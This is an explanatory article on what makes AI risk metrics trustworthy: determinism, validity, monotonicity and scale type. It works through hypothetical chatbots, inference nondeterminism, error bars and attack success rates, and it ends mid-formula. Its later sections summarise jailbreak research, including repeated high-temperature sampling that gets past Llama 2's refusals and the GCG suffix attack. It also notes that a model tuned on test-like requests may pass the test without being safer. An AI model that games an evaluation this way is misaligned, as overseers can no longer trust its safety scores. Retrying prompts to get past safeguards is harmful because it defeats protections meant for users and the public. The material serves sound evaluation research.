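# Mathematical properties of good AI risk metrics: determinism, validity, monotonicity and scale type

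## AI risk metrics and the properties asked of them

An AI risk metric is a rule that turns the results of tests on an AI system into a number, which should reflect how risky the system is. For example, a developer might send a chatbot a thousand requests for help with crimes and publish the number of replies that give real help. That number is the system's score, and the metric is the whole rule that produces it, including the requests, the chatbot's settings, and who or what decides whether a reply counts as help. A tester who changes any of these has a new metric, even if its name stays the same.

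People compare AI risk scores, average them and set limits on them, and the results can determine whether a company releases a system. These operations make sense only if the scores have certain properties. A metric should be deterministic, giving an unchanged system the same score; valid, measuring the intended risk; and monotonic, giving a safer system a better score. Differences or ratios between scores should also be meaningful, which depends on the scores' scale type.

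Metrics supply the numbers in a risk assessment, which can also contain descriptions and judgements. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, compare assessing a finished AI model to a home inspection, in which an expert examines a house without having seen it built and then writes a report.

A metric's construct is the property it should capture. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on validity in AI evaluation, defines a construct as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness. The share of textbook linear algebra questions that a model gets right is not a construct in this sense, because people can measure it directly. A construct needs an operational definition, which states what counts as evidence of it, and then observable proxies. For the chatbot, the construct is its tendency to help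 with harmful requests, and the proxy is the count of harmful replies.

Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, describes the aim of risk assessment in these terms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, uses the AI Act's definition of risk, which also combines the probability and severity of harm. To estimate the risk from a chatbot's tendency to help with crimes, one would also have to know how many people ask, whether the help works, and how bad the outcome would be, none of which is included in a count of harmful replies. Many metrics called "AI risk metrics" measure one component of risk, and their users make assumptions about the rest.

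### Two chatbots and a thousand requests

Suppose testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests, once each, to two chatbots. Chatbot A gives 20 harmful answers and chatbot B gives 30. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, so it is 2% for A and 3% for B. If the requests contain tricks for getting around a chatbot's safety training, this fraction is called the attack success rate. It is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed, under a stated attack and judging rule.

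The failure rate uses only half of a standard table, the confusion matrix, which sorts the decisions of any yes-or-no classifier into four cells. A chatbot is such a classifier in so far as it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the usual vocabulary a "positive" is a case that the classifier flags, here a request that the chatbot refuses. To fill the second row, suppose that the testers also send 1,000 harmless requests, of which A refuses 150 and B refuses 40. (Any reply without harmful content to a harmful request counts as a refusal.)

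| | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | True positive: A 980, B 970 | False negative: A 20, B 30 |
| Harmless request | False positive: A 150, B 40 | True negative: A 850, B 960 |

In these terms the failure rate is the number of false negatives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, so it ignores the second row of the table. Counting every mistake in the table gives 170 for A and 70 for B out of 2,000 requests, which ranks B first. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two metrics measure different constructs. If the construct is the tendency to help with harmful requests, A's needless refusals make it less useful but no more dangerous, and a chatbot that refused everything would correctly get a perfect score.

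The example also involves a second confusion matrix, for the judge that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The judge is often another language model, and it makes its own false positives and false negatives. Suppose that both chatbots gave 20 harmful answers, but B tends to discuss the crime at length while declining to help, and the judge mislabels 1% of B's 980 harmless replies as harmful. That adds about ten to B's count, so the testers would see 20 harmful answers from A and 30 from B, even though the two chatbots are equally safe on these requests.

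### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of a score is to compare models, and in the EU such a comparison can now have regulatory consequences. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary tool that developers of general-purpose models can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories may skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Lower scores are safer here because high scores on these benchmarks indicate capabilities that could do harm. A model that meets this and the other conditions does not need an independent external evaluation.

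Developers also track one system over time. Signatories of the Code run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. If chatbot A's count rose from 20 to 30 after an update, its developer would want to know whether the update caused the increase.

A company can also set a limit on the score. If it accepts at most 25 harmful answers in 1,000, it would release A and hold back B. The signatories divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers and go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment. Where to set the limit is a separate question from how to measure the risk. Piorkowski and colleagues note that some thresholds are absolute, such as a normal blood sugar below 140 mg/dL, while many depend on context, as a safe speed depends on the road. A limit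 depends more on the score's accuracy than a comparison does, since an error that added ten to every chatbot's count would not change the ranking but would push A over the limit.

Finally, people combine scores into one figure for a whole system, by averaging the results of several tests or multiplying a probability by a severity. This is the most demanding use because it involves arithmetic on the scores.

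### A list of properties and its revision

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards of IBM Research wanted assessments that an organisation could run on a model it had bought or inherited, without access to the people who built it. They named five dimensions of risk for which computable metrics already existed: performance, fairness, privacy, robustness against attack, and explainability. They found more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, and a list of desirable properties could help justify choosing one over another.

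In their first version, of September 2022, they asked that a metric be objective, reproducible, comparable, applicable and monotonic. To be reproducible, they wrote, a metric "should not rely on randomness". In January 2023 they replaced the list with reliable, valid, significant, applicable and monotonic.

The most instructive change concerns randomness. "Reliable" still means that an unchanged system should consistently get the same value, whoever does the measuring. But the new definition allows some randomness in a metric's computation, provided that the evaluator separates random changes in the value from real ones, for example by measuring several times and taking the average and standard deviation. Suppose that five runs on chatbot A gave 18, 23, 20, 17 and 22 harmful answers. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, which shows roughly how much a single run can vary.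 The 2022 wording would have excluded this metric, along with most tests of a chatbot as people actually use it, because language models normally choose their words partly by a random draw. That wording describes determinism, which requires exactly the same score on every repetition, while the new one describes reliability, which requires only that repeated scores vary little, by an amount that the evaluator knows and reports.

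The authors first listed validity by name in the revision, where they wrote only that the metric should measure the construct the evaluator is interested in. At one sentence, it is the shortest item on the list, and probably the hardest to satisfy. Elsewhere, the authors warn that a metric is at best a proxy, and that people who work with AI metrics tend to confuse the construct with what they compute.

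"Applicable" means that a metric should work across types of model, so that one can compare a decision tree with a neural network. This affects how many comparisons a metric permits, and it is hardly in doubt for two chatbots that both take in and return text. "Monotonic" means that an improvement along the metric's risk dimension should show up in the score. This could mean plain monotonicity, which requires only that the better system's score be no worse, or strict monotonicity, which requires it to be better. A test with 1,000 requests can easily fail the strict version, because two very safe chatbots may both score zero even if one is safer.

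The paper calls the list a starting point and adds further properties for summary scores. It gives no formal definitions. It says that its five dimensions have metrics with these properties, but it does not check any metric against the list.

### The scale hidden in "significant"

Under "significant", Piorkowski and colleagues write that when two models get different values on the same metric, the difference "should indicate something meaningful about the difference in risk between the two models". This has little to do with statistical significance, since noise already falls under "reliable". The quoted sentence predates 2023 and appeared in the first version under "comparable".

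If system B's count is ten higher than system A's, the difference may be meant to show only that B is riskier, or also how much riskier it is. To show which is riskier, the scores only have to put systems in the right order. To show how much riskier, equal differences in score must also represent equal differences in risk, so that going from 30 to 20 reduces risk as much as going from 130 to 120. Correct order doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a metric grades systems from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the grades only rank them. An evaluator could relabel the grades 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 without losing any information, but the gap between the two worst grades would grow from 1 to 40.

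A scale type specifies which relabellings of the scores are harmless, and until that is settled nobody can tell whether a difference in scores is meaningful. This requirement belongs to measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent an attribute and which statements about the numbers are then also true of the attribute. The paper describes its properties as adapted from statistics, and for this one it cites a textbook on statistical decision theory. It does not name a scale type, so a reader who wants to apply "significant" to an actual metric has to supply one.

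### Official demands

Calls for such properties have since moved from research papers into official documents. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, found no standards for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations and proposed four requirements for the EU: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The first three are now in the third appendix of the Code of Practice, under which signatories ensure that their model evaluations have internal validity (results that are as scientifically accurate as possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws), external validity (results that can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. In the European Commission text, reproducibility means the ability to obtain "consistent" results from the same data, code and conditions, which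 is closer to reliability than to determinism.

The appendix does not require monotonicity or specify a scale type, although other parts of the Code depend on both. The rule that a model with lower or equal scores may count as similarly safe works only if risk rises and falls with the scores. The European Commission also lets signatories express a risk estimate in formats that permit very different arithmetic: a single word such as "critical", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

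In the *Singapore Consensus* section on metrology, the science of measurement, Song and colleagues find that current approaches to AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Benchmarks and audits, they add, often have weak validity, including construct validity, the accurate measurement of abstract concepts such as deception. They argue that better measurement would allow more reliable comparisons between systems and smaller safety margins.

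The United States has so far relied on voluntary guidance. In January 2026 its standards institute, NIST, released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". NIST lists as an open question how evaluators can ensure that their instruments are reliable and valid, and notes that claims about a system's capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measured. A companion report applies a family of statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and NIST concludes that the statistical models often quantify a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

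Guidance on how to run a test doesn't fully explain how to interpret the result. The best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover interpretation. It also excludes refusal testing, the kind of test used on the two chatbots.

### What "A is safer than B" takes for granted

A reader who sees 20 harmful answers for chatbot A and 30 for chatbot B will conclude that A is safer. Each of the four properties is a way to check whether that conclusion is justified.

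- Would A get 20 again if the testers repeated the whole procedure tomorrow, with nothing about A changed? If it might get 26, and B might get 24, the order of the two could be an accident of the day.
- Do these 1,000 requests, with this judge, capture the tendency to help with harmful requests? A's developer may have trained it on requests much like the ones in the test, in which case A has learned to refuse the test and may do no better than B with the public.
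- Does a safer chatbot always get a lower count? The count treats all harmful answers alike. If a new version of B stopped giving eleven tips on shoplifting and started giving one usable recipe for a nerve agent, its count would fall from 30 to 20 while the expected harm could rise.
- How much safer is A? B's failure rate is 1.5 times A's. But A refuses 98% of the requests and B refuses 97%, and the ratio of those two figures is about 1.01. Both ratios are correct arithmetic on the same results, and neither is yet a ratio of risks.

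## Determinism, or whether an unchanged system gets the same score

A deterministic metric would give chatbot A the same score, 20 harmful answers, on every repetition, as long as nobody changed the chatbot or the test. Let M(s, c) be the score of a system s under a set-up c, which includes the requests, the chatbot's settings and the judge. The metric is deterministic if M(s, c) has the same value every time s is tested under c.

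Determinism alone is easy to achieve, since a rule that gives every chatbot a score of 20 is deterministic. Determinism matters because noise in the scores can look like a real change in the system, such as the effect of an update.

### Six sources of variation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

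The random draw is one of six reasons why two measurements of what looks like the same chatbot can differ.

| Source | What changes between measurements | What holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw of each token | Greedy decoding, or a fixed random seed |
| Numerical noise | Rounding errors, which depend on server load | Software that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Test items | Which 1,000 requests the testers picked | Reusing the same requests |
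| Prompt wording | The phrasing, language or role around a request | Reusing the same text |
| Judge | The label for one and the same answer | A deterministic judge, or stored labels |
| Model updates | The system itself, under an unchanged name | A dated snapshot of the model |

If a score changes because the requests or their wording changed, that doesn't violate determinism, since the set-up is new. Such changes still matter because people read a score as a fact about harmful requests in general. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on cultural values and found that changing the role, topic, language or temperature could shift absolute scores by more than 20% of the scale, while the ranking of the models held. Whether risk tests behave the same way is an open question. If they do, a change of wording could leave a ranking of chatbots intact but make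 a fixed limit on the score useless.

A tester may not know that a system has changed. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that cloud providers can put a new version behind an old name. They note that OpenAI gives users a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes, but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

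The same prompt often produces different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This is partly because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,234, rounds that to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale.

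*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the changing order mainly to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Servers batch users' requests to use the hardware efficiently, and the routines that do the sums (kernels) split the sums up differently for different batch sizes. The rounding errors in one person's answer therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The post rejects the common explanation that the order changes mainly because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication on a GPU gives bit-for-bit identical results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes the variation to batch size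 in another widely used serving program, and describes a deterministic mode for it.

Most of these errors have no visible effect, because the most likely token stays the most likely. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". A tiny numerical change reverses their order, so greedy decoding picks "butter". Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the text can change too.

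Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

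The fix slows generation. In a separate test on a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short outputs in 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to code that nobody had optimised yet. Someone with a private machine may not need special kernels. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, got deterministic results from a small Llama model by running it on their own GPUs without the usual optimisations.

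Testers of commercial models can't use either option because they don't control the servers. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes sending each prompt ten times to two of Anthropic's models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models don't let the user set a temperature. GPT-5 is one, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

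### How far scores move

A system's score can stay the same even when its text changes, and published estimates of how much scores vary seem hard to reconcile. Atil and colleagues reported the most alarming ones. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks, the best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than the worst. They also reported a gap of up to 70%, which is easy to misread because it compares two hypothetical runs, one assembled from the best answer to each question across the ten runs and the other from the worst.

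The 15 points are real, but the tasks were short, with 100 to 282 questions. On the college mathematics task, which has 100, the larger Llama model got 63 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. If each of those were an independent coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of ten runs would typically beat the worst by about 12. With 10,000 questions and the same share of coin tosses, that gap would be about 1.2 points. (This is a rough guide, since the scores of repeated runs didn't follow a normal distribution.)

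Longer tests do seem to behave this way. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question in a general-knowledge benchmark ten times. At low temperatures, small models typically gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten to only 50–80% of the questions. Yet the standard deviation of their overall accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.7 points, because changes from right to wrong largely cancelled changes from wrong to right.

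*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, January 2026) bears on why some models are steadier than others. The researchers ran four models, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times alongside other prompts, and recorded token probabilities instead of text. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01% across the runs, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved the most, which follows from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. A small change d in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 0.5 and 0.01d when p is 0.99.

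The movements were similar in all four models. Fu and colleagues infer that when one model's benchmark results vary more than another's, the cause is probably the models' token probabilities or the length of their answers, rather than a difference in numerical noise. They ran no accuracy benchmark to test this, but it doesn't conflict with the swings that Atil and colleagues measured. The same rounding error will change more answers from a model that more often gives two tokens similar probabilities. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs were less stable, as expected if each extra token is another chance to diverge. Double-digit swings between identical runs are therefore believable for 2024 models on tests with few items, but they are a poor guide to how much scores will vary on a test with thousands.

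### Refusals that flip

The worrying case for a risk metric is a chatbot that refuses a harmful request in one run and answers it in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts got more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed.

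That range mixes temperatures, which a real test would normally hold fixed. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Many flips were also between neighbouring labels, so the average over all 20 combinations fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. The headline figure is also weak evidence about the requests that could do the most damage, because in one of the models the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. By Larsen's criterion, 89% of those prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

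Larsen also separated some of the judge's noise from the model's. At temperature zero, 154 prompts drew five identical replies from the model Qwen 2.5, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. For a Llama model it did so on 1 of 643. (Two judges can also disagree systematically about what counts as harmful, which is a matter of their rating scales.)

Overall scores changed less between runs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that re-running a test changed the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests by only 0.01 to 0.06. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, the overall attack success rate also stayed relatively stable over three runs of 60 cases with one agent set-up.

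On this evidence, a total over many requests is much steadier than the verdict on any single request. But the refusal studies used small models, and Pinhanez and colleagues found that models of 50 to 80 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions far more consistently than small ones. Larsen's percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for the largest commercial systems.

### An error bar for the two chatbots

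How large an error should the testers report? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a larger population of possible items. In the chatbot example, let x be the probability that the chatbot answers a given request harmfully. One reply scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, so its score has variance x(1 − x). Let V be the variance of x from request to request, and let W be the average of x(1 − x) over the requests. If the testers send n requests and collect K replies to each, then

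variance of the mean score = (V + W/K) / n

and the standard error is the square root of this. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so with one reply per request the variance is 1/4 divided by n. Four replies per request cut it in half. No number of replies brings it below 1/12 divided by n, since repetition doesn't change which requests are in the test. More requests shrink both terms.

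With one reply per request and scores of 0 or 1, V + W is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. For chatbot A that is 0.02 × 0.98, which gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points over 1,000 requests. For B, with a failure rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.54 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.44² + 0.54², or about 0.7 points. The observed difference of 1 point therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 2.4. Because that interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown that A is safer. At the same failure rates, the interval would exclude zero with about 1,900 requests per chatbot.

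But the testers sent both chatbots the same requests, so they can reduce the standard error by taking the difference on each request, as Miller recommends. The size of the reduction depends on how much the failures overlap. If B failed on all 20 of the requests that A failed on, plus ten others, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.3 points and the result is clear. If the two never failed on the same request, it stays at 0.7. Readers can't tell from the totals of 20 and 30 how much the failures overlap, which is a good reason to publish results item by item.

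The formula also shows how much repeating a test reduces the error. Five runs of the same requests on chatbot A gave counts of harmful answers with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The full standard error for one run is 4.4 harmful answers in 1,000, so run-to-run noise accounts for about a third of the variance and the choice of requests for the rest. Averaging five runs lowers the standard error from 4.4 to about 3.8, and no number of runs would lower it below 3.6. If the testers care only about these 1,000 requests, the choice of requests adds no error, and the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.1.

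All this assumes the requests are independent. A tester who puts each of 100 requests into ten attack templates has 1,000 prompts but far less information than 1,000 separate requests would give. To correct for this, Miller computes the standard error from groups of related items. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

### What temperature zero measures

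Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. This applies to a tester who sets it to zero and treats the result as fixed despite any remaining numerical noise. Miller's two examples both use a true-or-false test in which the model answers with one token. Let x now be the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it scores 1 on every item where x is above 1/2 and 0 on every item where x is below 1/2.

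In Miller's first example, x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the expected score is 1/2 at either temperature. Greedy decoding raises the variance of the item means from 1/12 to 1/4, because half the items now score 1 and the other half 0. At temperature 1, a single reply per item already had a total variance of 1/4 (1/12 between items plus 1/6 within them). Greedy decoding therefore doesn't lower the total variance, and the tester can no longer lower it by collecting more replies per item.

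The other example spreads x evenly from 1/3 to 1, which makes the expected score at temperature 1 equal to 2/3. The items with x above 1/2 make up (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/3) = 3/4 of the total, so at temperature zero the expected score is 3/4. The variance of the item means goes from 1/27 to 3/16, about five times as much. Here determinism has also introduced a bias: the score is repeatable, but it overstates how well the model does at temperature 1. (Didenko and colleagues present the rise to 1/4 and the shift to 3/4 as one example, but they come from different distributions.)

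With harmful requests this bias can hide failures. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of answering any harmful request and otherwise refuses. If a single token decided the outcome, the chatbot would refuse all 1,000 requests under greedy decoding and score zero. Users at temperature 1 would get about 20 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Joshi and colleagues argue on such grounds that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare but dangerous outputs. But the average failure rate need not be higher at temperature 1. In Larsen's data the rate of full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies became less coherent. Failures also occur at temperature zero, where *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) puts the failure rate at about 5.5%.

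Repeated sampling makes it easy to change the quantity being measured without noticing. If a chatbot fails on a request with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2% and k = 100, that is 87%. The 87% is the relevant risk when someone can keep retrying until the chatbot fails, and the 2% when they ask only once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* concludes that testing with few samples underestimates the risk. This is true of the share of requests that ever fail, but one reply per request gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of AI agents, found that more runs exposed more vulnerable configurations in every model. That result is partly built into the measure, since a count of configurations that have failed at least once can't go down as runs are added.

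Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged. A rule that counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for every request. Manual inspection found at least one for about 42% of requests, and some of the other replies the rule had counted were incoherent text.

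Determinism is also of limited help in interpreting score changes after an update. Suppose chatbot A runs on fully deterministic software and its count goes from 20 to 30 after an update. The developer knows that something in the system caused the increase. But even a trivial update can shift the logits slightly and reverse many near-ties, so the new count may be little more than a fresh draw from the same range of possible counts. Judging whether A's tendency to help with crimes has changed still requires an error bar.

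### What testers can reasonably demand

A failure rate at a given temperature describes the distribution of a chatbot's replies, which can stay fixed while the number of failures varies slightly from sample to sample. Requiring the same count each time would push testers to choose temperature zero for the sake of tidy results. Determinism makes more sense as a requirement on the scoring rule, which turns a stored set of replies into a number. Anyone who applies the rule to the same replies should get the same score. Counting failures and dividing by the number of replies always gives the same score. A language-model judge isn't guaranteed to, even at temperature zero, but testers can publish its labels or run an open-weight judge on deterministic software. That software is slower, but speed matters less in testing than in a public service.

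The scoring rule needs a versioned set-up that specifies a dated snapshot of the model, the temperature, the exact prompts, the judge and the serving software, and keeps the raw replies on file. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which had models attack a vulnerable computer system, shows why the raw replies matter. An earlier draft reported that Claude refused at random 42% of the time. The researchers later withdrew the figure because they had counted capacity failures on Anthropic's servers as refusals, a mistake that no standard error would have revealed. The corrected count was zero refusals in 400 trials with several providers' models.

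The third demand is that a score be reported with its error, the number of replies per request, and the sources of variation the error covers. An error computed from five runs on fixed requests leaves out variation from the choice of requests, and even an error that includes it does not account for a biased judge. The size of the error limits the conclusions a score can support. For example, the EU's Code of Practice allows a "negligible" margin of error when a developer compares a new model with a reference model. If that margin were 0.1 percentage points on the test used for chatbots A and B, just getting the standard error of the difference down to the margin would take about 49,000 independent requests per chatbot.

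## Validity, or whether the score measures the intended risk

Suppose a tester counts the replies in which a chatbot uses the word "hibiscus" and publishes the count as a safety score. The scoring rule is deterministic, but the count doesn't measure safety. This example adapts one from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers on attack success rates.

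Published benchmarks can have a milder form of the same fault. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify the unsafe records among 571 records of AI agents at work. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of the records it flags that are unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690. That beats five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The program would get the same score on every run without any ability to recognise danger.

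Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. It therefore depends on how the score is read, not only on the test, a point Wang and colleagues take from the educational researcher Michael Kane. Chatbot A's 20 harmful answers in 1,000 may be good evidence that it refuses blunt requests from ordinary users but poor evidence that it would withstand a skilled attacker.

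### From the concept to the score

An argument for validity has to connect a vague concept to a number. Chouldechova and colleagues do this in steps, using a scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. The scheme starts with a background concept, the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word such as "safety". The tester picks one of these meanings and turns it into an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. The tester then builds an instrument to measure what the definition describes, and applies the instrument to get the score.

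The definition of an attack success rate has to specify which replies count as successes, which population of requests is of interest, and what the attacker knows and can do. For chatbot A, the rate might be defined as the probability that a reply gives practical help with a crime when a member of the public sends a single request. The instrument is the set of 1,000 requests plus the judge, and the score is 2%. The hibiscus metric fails at the definition, because counting more carefully would not connect it to safety. A good definition can still lead to a bad score if the requests are unrepresentative or the judge makes mistakes.

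Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that the steps hold. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews them for language models. Content validity means that the test items represent all the important parts of the construct. A test of whether chatbots help with crimes would lack it if the test asked only about shoplifting. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, so two tests of help with crimes should rank chatbots in roughly the same order.

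Discriminant validity means that the score does not agree too closely with measures of something else. If a test of whether chatbots help with crimes ranked them exactly as a mathematics exam does, it would probably be measuring general ability. Predictive validity means that the score predicts later behavior outside the test. Chatbots with a higher failure rate should go on to give the public more help with crimes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes convergent and discriminant validity as the core of the concept of construct validity that psychologists first formulated in 1955.

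### Comparing two attack success rates

Testers often use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when such a claim is justified, using the statistical distinction between estimands and estimates. An estimand is the quantity someone wants to know, such as the true probability that chatbot A helps with a crime. An estimate is the number a test produces, such as 2%. A comparison of two estimates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the estimands would be evidence of a difference in safety. Measurement validity requires that each estimate validly measure its estimand.

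They compare a failure of conceptual coherence to a drug trial that measures survival after three years on the old treatment but after two years on the new one. The new drug would look better even if it did nothing, and adding patients wouldn't correct the error. The mistake would be obvious in a medical journal, but it is harder to notice in attack success rates because the name doesn't include the number of attempts the attacker had.

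If chatbot A has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request on each independent attempt, a laboratory that sends each request once will report a rate of about 2%, and one that allows 50 attempts per request will report about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Comparing that 64% with chatbot B's single-attempt rate of 3% would make A look more than twenty times as dangerous.

There is no general formula for converting one rate into the other. The 64% assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed. If A failed on the same 20 requests every time and never on the other 980, its best-of-50 rate would still be 2%. With an average of 2% per attempt, the best-of-50 rate can be anywhere between 2% and 64%, depending on how the failures are spread over the requests. Which of two chatbots counts as safer can also depend on the attacker in the definition. If A fails on every request 2% of the time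 and B always fails on the same 30 requests, A is safer against people who ask once (2% versus 3%), but B is much safer against people who try 50 times (3% versus 64%).

### What repetition explains

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in well-known work. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which varies settings such as temperature, succeeded on 89% of requests to the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But they had 392 replies to choose from for each request with their own attack (eight at each of 49 settings), and only one with GCG. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

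To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 100 requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 replies at each setting. On the 13B model the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave a small chance to requests that had almost never worked. The average barely changed, and 49 attempts were enough to turn small chances into successes. (On the smaller 7B model the single-attempt rate rose more clearly, so settings may matter for some models.)

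They also tested repetition as an attack by sending 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without a jailbreak and at a temperature of 2. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, with about 50 tries each. Their best method reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. These results suggest that anyone who reports a best-of-many success rate for a new jailbreak should show that the jailbreak beats repeating the plain request.

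However, the 83% and 88% figures come from different judges, and part of the 83% may be judge error because each request had 50 tries at a high temperature.

### Errors in the judge and the requests

Two testers who agree on the attacker and the number of attempts can still get misleading rates. Let α be the true rate of harmful replies, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected score is then

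expected score = tα + f(1 − α)

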